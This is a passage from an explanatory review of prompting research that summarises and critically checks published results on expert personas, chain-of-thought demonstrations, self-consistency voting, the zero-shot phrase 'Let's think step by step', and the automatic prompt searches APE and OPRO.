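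But roles do change what models write. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested 162 personas on seven models and found that results varied more between personas than between 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details, such as the expert's name or a colour, often lowered performance, even in the largest models tested.

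Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a clearer loss of accuracy. They used ExpertPrompting to write expert descriptions of three lengths. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a description, 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that the descriptions put the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

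Their own results allow another explanation. With expert descriptions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social science questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so lost knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The description may have changed how the model laid out its answers or which option it favoured. Zheng and colleagues also found that none of their 162 short roles affected the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which lost accuracy in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The harm may therefore depend on how the description is worded or how the answers are scored.

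### Expert roles and style

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they measured conduct. On JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get around safety training, a model refused 53.2% of harmful requests without a "Safety Monitor" role, 62.1% with the shortest description of the role and 70.9% with the longest. The role amounts to a fairly direct instruction to watch for unsafe requests, whereas telling a model that it is a historian gives it no new facts about history.

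Expert roles had mixed effects on open-ended requests. When another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, expert roles raised the grades for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, but lowered those for programming by 0.65. In a writing task, the model produced a few plain sentences without the role, and an email with a subject line, a greeting and specific questions with it. In a math task, the model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36 without a role, but made a counting error when given the role of a math expert.

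To keep the gains without the losses, Hu and colleagues trained the effect of the roles into a small set of extra weights, much as in context distillation. Their method, PRISM, uses a gate to switch these weights on only for requests where a role is likely to help. With PRISM, Qwen2.5 kept its MMLU score of 71.7%, and its average grade on open-ended requests rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, graded several qualities of an answer separately. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 1,140 open-ended questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. One prompt named a general expert, such as an economist. Another used a more detailed role, which a program chose from a list of 38 with a language model's help.

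| Quality | No role | General expert | Detailed role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The average hardly changed because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancelled out. Answers with a detailed role were longer and contained more warnings and technical terms. This helped on requests for advice, for example about chest pain, where answers averaged 4.40 with the detailed role and 4.38 without a role. On requests to explain a concept, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, answers averaged 4.32 with the detailed role and 4.44 without one.

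Another model gave the accuracy grades in this test, so they are weaker evidence of correctness than MMLU scores. The depth grades have a similar problem to GPT-4's preferences in the ExpertPrompting study. Xiao and colleagues caution that the judge may favour professional vocabulary and longer answers, and an expert role tends to produce both.

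## Chain of thought in the demonstrations

Expert roles mostly changed how answers were written and did little for their correctness. Including written reasoning in the demonstrations improved correctness much more, at least for large models on multi-step problems. *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method and defined a chain of thought as a coherent series of short sentences that leads to the answer.

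The best-known example in "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" has a demonstration about tennis balls and a new question about apples in a cafeteria. The wording here is shortened.

| Part | Text | Who writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q₁ | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? | The researchers |
| R₁ | He started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. | The researchers |
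| A₁ | 11 | The researchers |
| Q | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6. How many does it have now? | The benchmark |
| R | It used 20 of 23, so 3 were left. It bought 6. 3 + 6 = 9. | The model |
| A | 9 | The model |

Without R₁ in the prompt, the model gave no reasoning either and answered 27. If R stands for reasoning, the few-shot production sequence becomes

Q → Q₁ R₁ A₁ Q ⇝ Q₁ R₁ A₁ Q R A

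A chain of thought differs from an explanation in that the reasoning comes before the answer. Reasoning can change the probability of each possible answer only if it comes first. Wei and colleagues avoided the word "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after the answer.

### Earlier uses of written steps

Before researchers prompted models to write out steps, they trained them to do so. Wei and colleagues credit the idea to Wang Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model from scratch to solve math problems by writing out the steps in ordinary language. Cobbe and colleagues later fine-tuned an existing language model on the written solutions in GSM8K, which worked much better than training it on the final answers alone.

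In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called the space for such steps a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, their models wrote out the steps taught in school: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, and then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. They fine-tuned models with up to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, but even the largest model without one did not. On numbers with nine or ten digits, models with a scratchpad improved as they got larger, while those without one failed completely.

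Nye and colleagues also tried scratchpads without training the model to use them. They put four worked examples in the prompt of a 137-billion-parameter model and asked it to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 20.1% right when the examples included the value of each term, and 8.8% when they gave only the result. Wei and colleagues also had the model write intermediate steps before the answer a few months later. But the scratchpads had a fixed layout that someone had to design for each task, whereas a chain of thought consists of ordinary sentences.

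In 2020, some users of GPT-3 discovered that the model did better when they led it through a problem in steps. The LessWrong forum post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes how one user got it to add a list of numbers through AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3. The user asked the model for the steps and corrected its answers. One copy of the model then returned the first number on the list while another kept a running total. The user did much of the planning, and a reader who tried the same opening got a confused reply. The post is an early record of the idea, but it doesn't show how much the steps helped.

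### Results by model size and number of steps

Wei and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations by hand, without refining them by trial and error, and used the same eight for all but one of their math benchmarks. The comparison prompt contained the same questions with answers only. They tested models from five families: LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex (a model trained on program code) from OpenAI. The GPT-3 models were instruction-tuned versions. All of the models used greedy decoding. These are some of the results on GSM8K, in percent correct:

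| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answers only | With reasoning | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| Codex | Not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

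The previous best score, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on thousands of examples and combined with a verifier, a second model trained to pick out correct solutions. The largest PaLM model beat that score with eight examples and no fine-tuning. Children aged 9 to 12 had scored about 60%.

Some papers give PaLM's score as 58.1%, a figure from an early version of the study. That version reported 56.5% for PaLM alone and 58.1% when a program redid the arithmetic in PaLM's equations. The final version reports 56.9% and 58.6%. Kojima and colleagues give 58.1% in their introduction and 56.9% in a table of results.

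Wei and colleagues concluded that chains of thought help only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and that smaller models write fluent but illogical ones. This threshold is rough. With chains of thought, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score and gained more than the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, so something other than size must matter too. They note that larger models often differ in other ways, such as the amount of computation used in training.

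To find out what changes as models get larger, Wei et al. (2022) read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In 20 of them the model had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out a step. The largest PaLM model corrected a substantial share of both kinds of error. One question asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy could cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

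The benefit also depends on the number of steps in a problem. On MultiArith, where each problem takes two operations, the largest PaLM model rose from 42.2% to 94.7% with reasoning. On a set of 562 one-step problems, such as adding 7 bottle caps to a box of 7, it scored 94.1% with or without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%, and the 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 87.9% to 85.6%. Each loss is about a dozen problems, too few to establish that reasoning does harm. The high scores without reasoning also left little room for improvement.

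Chains of thought also helped outside arithmetic, though less evenly. One task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". With chains of thought, the largest PaLM model's accuracy on this task rose from 7.6% to almost 100%. It also solved 63% of four-word names, although every demonstration had only two words, so the demonstrations evidently gave it a procedure it could extend. Its accuracy in judging whether sentences about sports were plausible rose from 80.5% to 95.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it gained only 1.8 points, and GPT-3 lost 6 points.

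### Which part of the reasoning helps

Reasoning adds several things to a demonstration at once, including equations, extra text and relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested these separately by changing the eight demonstrations. The next table shows accuracy for the largest LaMDA and PaLM models. The PaLM figures come from the early version of the study. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier problems that includes MultiArith and the one-step set.

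| Demonstrations contain | LaMDA, GSM8K | PaLM, GSM8K | LaMDA, MAWPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 6.5 | 17.9 | 43.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 21.7 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 17.7 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 18.0 | 43.6 |

Wei and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps only by producing an equation to calculate. Prompting with the equation alone gave about half the gain of full reasoning on MAWPS but little or none on GSM8K. They suggest that GSM8K questions are too complicated for the models to turn directly into an equation. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which treats minutes as points. The left side happens to equal 9, the correct total, but LaMDA miscalculated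 it. With full reasoning, LaMDA worked out 5 points for the second period and added them to the first 4.

One experiment had the model write dots instead of a chain of thought, to test whether extra text helps merely by giving the model more computation before it answers. The model had to write as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem, and accuracy stayed about the same as with answers only. So that many meaningless tokens didn't help a model that was never trained to use them. A full chain of thought is usually much longer than its equation, though, and the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from more tokens.

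Putting the reasoning after the answer tests whether the demonstrations help only by activating relevant knowledge in the model. The prompt contains the same sentences, but the gain disappears. When tracking whether a coin is heads up after several flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with reasoning before the answer, 50.2% with reasoning after it and 49.0% with none. The improvement therefore depends on the text that the model generates before its answer.

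The gain also doesn't depend on one person's wording. Two other researchers on the team wrote their own reasoning for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with these versions. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately concise version, and about 12.6% with each of three random sets of examples from GSM8K's training data, which had solutions by hired workers. All of these scores beat the 6.5% it got without reasoning in the examples. Wording still mattered, though. On the coin task, LaMDA's accuracy was 99.6%, 77.5% or 71.4% depending on who had written the reasoning. In a preliminary test of reversing a list of five words, two of the researchers could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

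The reasoning in the demonstrations does not have to be correct. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced the numbers in the reasoning with random ones but kept the final answers, which produced lines such as "7 + 6 = 5". LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%. Min and colleagues similarly found that random labels often do little damage. Here too, the model seems to take the form of a solution from the demonstrations and rely on its training for the arithmetic, though the GSM8K test used only one model, and its accuracy was low to begin with.

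### Reading right and wrong solutions

A model could write plausible reasoning and reach the correct answer by luck. Wei and colleagues checked 50 solutions in which LaMDA had answered a GSM8K question correctly. The reasoning was sound in all but two of them according to the paper's main text, or all but one according to its appendix. In the problem LaMDA got right by luck, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA worked out that each group has 12 penguins and then gave 12 as the number left, without subtracting anything.

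In math problems, a wrong method seldom produces the right number, but Wei and colleagues warn that lucky answers are much more likely in yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. So this check is evidence of sound reasoning behind correct answers to math problems, but not in tasks where guessing often works.

They also read 50 solutions with wrong answers and sorted them by what it would take to correct them:

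| Problem with the reasoning | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Only a calculation was wrong | 8% |
| A number was in the wrong place | 16% |
| One step was missing | 22% |
| It needed major changes | 54% |

In an example of a missing step, one recipe has 20 instructions and another has twice as many. LaMDA correctly gave the second recipe 40 instructions but did not add the first 20. A calculator would have fixed only the 8% of errors in the first row, which is consistent with the small gains from redoing the arithmetic. Most of the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the question, and more examples of tidy reasoning may not correct those.

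### Self-consistency

With greedy decoding, a single mistake in the chain can spoil the answer. Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which takes a vote among several chains:

1. The model receives the usual prompt with reasoning in the demonstrations.
2. It generates many completions by sampling, so that the chains differ. For PaLM, the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and 40 completions.
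3. A program extracts the final answer from each completion and returns the most frequent one.

As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for an answer approaches its total probability over all chains:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(chain, answer | prompt)

One of their examples is about Henry, who rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. With invented probabilities, the vote could go as follows:

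| Chain | Answer | Probability | Expected votes out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 | 25 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 = 25 | 25 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Five other chains with different wrong answers | Various | 0.05 each | 2 each |

The most probable chain is wrong, but the answer 25 gets 18 votes in total and the answer 40 gets only 12. In terms of productions, the sampled production runs 40 times on the same string, and a fixed production, like some of Post's original ones, combines the 40 results into one answer.

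Self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% and Codex's from 60.1% to 78.0%. Other kinds of voting helped less. When Wang and colleagues put the demonstrations in 40 different orders and took a vote among LaMDA's greedy answers, its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.2%. A vote among 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%. Variety in the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the voting itself.

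Voting could also reverse a loss of accuracy from reasoning. On RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, PaLM scored 84.8% with answers only, 79.1% with reasoning and 86.3% with a vote among chains. However, the answers-only prompt had just one attempt at each question, while the vote used 40 samples. Forty samples take about 40 times as much computation as one, although Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 gave most of the benefit.

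A vote makes results worse when the most probable answer is wrong. If 40 had a probability of 0.45 in the example and the correct answer, 25, had 0.30, a single sample would be right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples would almost always choose 40. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting makes small models' results worse on most hard science problems. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which problems were safe to vote on.

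Strong models have less to gain from voting because they often solve a problem on the first try. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) finds that their accuracy levels off after a few samples and sometimes falls with more. Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another, as in the last row of the example. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when the mode was on, which makes agreement among chains weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

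### Reasoning demonstrations with later models

Instruction-tuned models from 2024 often write out their reasoning without seeing examples of it. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demonstrations still help such models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, told the model to reason step by step, so the comparison measures only what the demonstrations add to that instruction.

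On GSM8K, a scoring error made demonstrations look more helpful than they were. The standard scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer, but the prompt included an instruction to put the answer in a box. Models without demonstrations often wrote something after the box, so the program marked correct answers wrong. After Cheng and colleagues corrected this, most of the stronger models did as well or better without demonstrations. Weaker or older models, such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, still improved considerably with them.

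Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations. They report that replacing half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 suggest that "ignore" is too strong, because the demonstrations changed many of its answers on GSM8K. It made almost the same number of mistakes with eight demonstrations as with none, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times. It got another 92 wrong only without demonstrations and 91 only with them.

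*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports that chain of thought improved mostly the same benchmarks, by similar amounts, whether or not the prompt contained solved examples.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three mid-sized models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral (7 billion parameters) specializes in math, while Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) are general-purpose. They used 1 to 16 random demonstrations from the training data and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the best score with each kind of demonstration.

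| Model | Problem alone | Demonstrations from the dataset | Demonstrations by the model itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathstral | 83.8 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Demonstrations from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points but raised Llama's by 13. Pushkin and colleagues say that Qwen2.5 scored no more than 83.4% with such demonstrations, about 5 points below its score on the problem alone, but their results table includes a score of 87.6% with four demonstrations. That is a loss of only 1 point, so only Mathstral's results are clear evidence of harm.

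The way the researchers extracted answers had a much larger effect. With one demonstration, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format, a number after four hash signs. It scored 86.9% on the same solutions when the researchers asked it for its final number. With 16 demonstrations, these scores were 81.1% and 84.5%. Judged by the second method, the model gets slightly worse at the problems with extra demonstrations and learns only where to put the answer, though the first method makes it seem to learn a great deal.

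Pushkin and colleagues attribute Mathstral's drop in accuracy to the effort of imitating an unfamiliar style. Unreadable answers cannot explain it, since fewer than 1% were invalid with eight demonstrations. Their results with demonstrations written by the models themselves support this explanation. They had each model solve the training problems after the phrase "Let's think step by step" and kept the solutions with the right answer. With these demonstrations, Mathstral did better than when given the problem alone, though slightly worse than the 86.1% it reached with the phrase and no demonstrations.

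## The phrase "Let's think step by step"

A model can also produce a chain of thought without any demonstrations. Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was often enough to start one, and that the same sentence worked on arithmetic, coin flips and questions about dates. Such a sentence is called a trigger phrase, and the method is called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

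### Two calls to the model

In the first call, a program writes the question after "Q:" and the trigger phrase after "A:", so the phrase begins the answer. The model then continues with its reasoning. The program appends an answer cue and sends the whole text back to the model, which completes the cue. The question below is from MultiArith, with shortened wording.

| Part | Text | Who writes it |
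| --- | --- | --- |
| Q | Megan got 11 pieces of candy from neighbors and 5 from her sister. If she eats 8 a day, how long will they last? | The benchmark |
| T | Let's think step by step. | The researchers |
| R | She has 16 pieces in total. At 8 pieces a day, that is two days. | The model, in the first call |
| U | Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is | The researchers |
| A | 2 | The model, in the second call |

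When the question was followed directly by "The answer (arabic numerals) is", the model answered 3 days.

With T for the trigger phrase and U for the answer cue, the production sequence is

Q → Q T ⇝ Q T R → Q T R U ⇝ Q T R U A

This sequence is derived from the procedure that Kojima and colleagues describe. Sumers and colleagues include the method in their 2023 table of productions, but with only one call, Q → Q T ⇝ Q T A. They treat the reasoning as part of the answer and leave out the cue.

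Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting needs only one call because the demonstrations end with "The answer is" and a result, which the model imitates. A trigger phrase doesn't show the model how to finish, so a second call adds a cue for the answer. Kojima and colleagues used different cues for numbers, multiple-choice letters and yes-or-no answers. A program then took the first number, capital letter, "yes" or "no" in the completion. For example, it would take 375 from "probably 375 and 376".

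The second call sometimes completes the reasoning as well. Kojima and colleagues limited most models to 128 tokens per call, and with a different trigger phrase, the reasoning about Megan's candy broke off after "If Megan only eats 8 pieces of candy a day,". The second call added the cue after this unfinished sentence, and the model still answered 2 days.

### Results

These are some of the results for text-davinci-002, in percent correct:

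| Test | No phrase | Trigger phrase | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 |
| SingleEq (easier math problems) | 74.6 | 78.0 | +3.4 |
| AddSub (easier math problems) | 72.2 | 69.6 | −2.6 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 | +57.4 |
| Tracking three objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | +21.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 |

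Like demonstrations that included reasoning, the phrase helped a lot on problems with several steps and helped little or hurt on easy ones. It did not help with commonsense questions, where the model could reason plausibly and still choose the wrong option. For example, when asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house" instead of the correct option, "child's room".

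Kojima and colleagues also compared the phrase with demonstrations, using the same eight as Wei and colleagues:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight demonstrations, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Trigger phrase | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two demonstrations with reasoning | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Eight demonstrations with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with reasoning, plus the phrase | 92.8 | 51.5 |

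The phrase did far better than eight solved examples without reasoning and gave about four fifths of the gain from eight examples with reasoning, although it contains no information about math. This suggests that text-davinci-002 could already write useful reasoning and that the demonstrations mostly got it to do so. The remaining gap may come from different kinds of errors. With the phrase, the model sometimes only restated the question, or reached the right answer and then kept going. In an AddSub problem about the cost of three video games, it correctly added the prices to get $22.58, then subtracted 4 because the buyer already owned four games.

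The largest PaLM model had similar gains, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The phrase did little for small models. After "Let's think step by step", GPT-2 repeated a sentence about a boy eating 32 cupcakes until it ran out of tokens, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and so on without filling in any steps.

### How the answer cue changed the baseline

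StrategyQA seems to contradict the result for commonsense questions. It consists of yes-or-no questions that require unstated intermediate steps, such as whether JPEG would be a good format for an image of a detailed drawing. The phrase appeared to raise accuracy on it from 12.7% to 54.8%. But Kojima and colleagues also ran their tests with the plain cue "The answer is", and then the gain disappeared:

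| Test | Cue | No phrase | Trigger phrase | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | "The answer (Yes or No) is" | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 |
| StrategyQA | "The answer is" | 54.3 | 52.3 | −2.0 |
| Coin flips | "The answer (Yes or No) is" | 12.8 | 91.4 | +78.6 |
| Coin flips | "The answer is" | 53.8 | 87.8 | +34.0 |
| Dates | "Among A through F, the answer is" | 49.3 | 67.5 | +18.2 |
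| Dates | "The answer is" | 33.6 | 61.8 | +28.2 |

(With the trigger phrase, each cue began with "Therefore".)

Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a score near 13%. Either the model gave the opposite of the right answer most of the time, or many of its completions contained no "yes" or "no" for the program to find. The second explanation seems more likely, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it. Both cues improved accuracy on coin flips, and the gain from the specific cue was more than twice the gain from the plain one. On the questions about dates, the plain cue lowered accuracy below the baseline.

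The main arithmetic results hardly depend on the cue used to elicit the final answer. When that cue was "The answer is", adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 22.7% to 79.3% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 40.5% on GSM8K.

### What a trigger phrase has to say

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002 to find out whether the meaning of the phrase matters. They sorted the phrases into those that encourage reasoning, those that are misleading and those that are irrelevant. The table shows ten of the 16.

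| Phrase | Type | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let's think step by step. | Encouraging | 78.7 |
| First, | Encouraging | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | Encouraging | 72.2 |
| Let's think | Encouraging | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | Encouraging | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7 |
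| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1 |

The model scored 17.7% without a phrase, between 45.7% and 78.7% with the nine encouraging phrases, between 9.3% and 18.8% with the four misleading ones, and between 13.1% and 17.5% with the three irrelevant ones. The tests with irrelevant phrases also included a second call and an answer cue, so the call and cue alone can't explain the gain from the encouraging phrases.

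In Webson and Pavlick's tests, by contrast, irrelevant instructions worked about as well as proper ones. There the model only had to choose a label, and it could work out the task from the pair of sentences. Here the phrase affected whether any reasoning came before the answer. After the remark about the restaurant, the model immediately wrote that Megan's candy would last 2.2 days. (It then completed the cue with "2", which counted as correct.)

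A phrase can work without asking for reasoning. "First," scored almost as well as the best phrase, probably because an answer that starts this way usually continues with a step. "Let's think" scored about 20 points lower, even though it asks for thought. On a question about how long some candy would last, the model continued "Let's think" with "about this in terms of days" and concluded that the candy would last 16 days.

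The model sometimes did what a misleading phrase described, so the low scores of these phrases don't all mean that it failed to reason. When instructed to reach an incorrect answer, it worked out that the candy in the question would last 3 days, labeled this incorrect and answered 4. Another phrase proposed counting the letter "a" in the question, and the model reported 11 of them and answered 11 days.

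### Demonstrations from a different task

Unlike a trigger phrase, demonstrations are usually written for a particular task. Kojima and colleagues tested demonstrations that didn't match the task by putting CommonsenseQA examples with reasoning before math problems from AQUA-RAT and MultiArith. AQUA-RAT answers are multiple-choice, like those in the demonstrations, while MultiArith requires a number.

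| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Commonsense demonstrations with reasoning | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| Trigger phrase | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Math demonstrations with reasoning | 39.0 | 88.2 |

Kojima and colleagues concluded that the commonsense demonstrations helped more when their answer format matched the task's. In percentage points, though, the gains were almost the same, 9.5 on AQUA-RAT and 9.3 on MultiArith. The difference appears only when these gains are compared with those from math demonstrations. They were 57% as large on AQUA-RAT and 13% as large on MultiArith.

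They took this as support for Min and colleagues' finding that models mostly pick up the format from demonstrations. The support is weak because the two tests differ in more than their answer format, and because AQUA-RAT has only 254 questions, so the gain there is about 24 questions. The MultiArith result shows more clearly that reasoning about an unrelated subject is a poor substitute for a general request to reason.

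### APE: selecting from many candidates

Kojima and colleagues wrote their phrases by hand and left open how to find better ones automatically. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used a language model to write the candidates. Their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), works as follows:

1. A language model reads a few solved examples of a task and proposes instructions that would lead to those answers. The default is 50 proposals.
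2. A program adds each proposed instruction to a small random sample of training questions, and the target model answers them.
3. The program scores each instruction, usually by the share of correct answers.
4. It discards the instructions with low scores and tests the others on new questions.
5. When only a few are left, it scores them on the whole training set and returns the best one.

The model can also write variations of the best instructions between rounds, but this improved the results only slightly. On 24 simple language tasks, APE's instructions did at least as well as those written by people.

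To improve on "Let's think step by step", Zhou and colleagues first used that phrase to generate reasoning for a set of questions, and kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers. APE then searched for a phrase T, starting with "Let's", that made this reasoning as probable as possible. In other words, it looked for a high average value of

log P(R | Q, T)

The result was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...". With this phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 82.0% on MultiArith, 3.3 points (about 20 questions) more than with the original, and 43.0% on GSM8K, 2.3 points (about 30 questions) more. The two phrases are unsurprisingly similar, since the search rewarded phrases that led to the reasoning the original had already produced.

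Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, tested both phrases on 198 multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and medicine. They measured agreement with the correct answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with APE's phrase and 0.80 with the original, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with the original phrase (0.66 against 0.62). These results don't show that APE's phrase is better in general.

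This kind of search also depends on choosing the right score. Zhou and colleagues used APE on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some of the instructions APE found made answers very truthful by getting the model to reply "No comment".

### OPRO: learning from earlier scores

In APE's basic form, the model proposes instructions without knowing how well others have done. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave it this information. Their method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), uses one model to write phrases and another to test them, though the same model can do both. For GSM8K, it works as follows:

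1. A program writes a "meta-prompt" containing the best 20 phrases so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, and three training problems that show where the phrase will go. It ends by asking for a new phrase with as high a score as possible.
2. The first model completes the meta-prompt eight times at temperature 1, which gives eight new phrases.
3. The second model solves a fixed sample of training problems (3.5% of the training set, or about 260) with each new phrase, at temperature 0.
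4. The program adds the phrases and their scores to the list and returns to step 1, for 200 rounds by default.
5. The researchers test the best phrases on the full test set.

One search for a better phrase used PaLM 2-L, a base model from Google, to solve the problems. It started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% in round 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% in round 6. The best phrase appeared in round 107: "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2% on the test set.

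The next table compares phrases on the GSM8K test set. Text-bison is an instruction-tuned model from the same family.

| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| APE's phrase | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| OPRO's best phrase for the model | 80.2 | 68.5 |

The best phrase for text-bison was "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:". The phrase made much less difference to this model than to PaLM 2-L. APE's phrase scored higher than the original on text-bison but 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. Placement may explain part of this, because the phrases came at the start of the answer for PaLM 2-L but before the question for text-bison, except for OPRO's best phrase, which came after the question.

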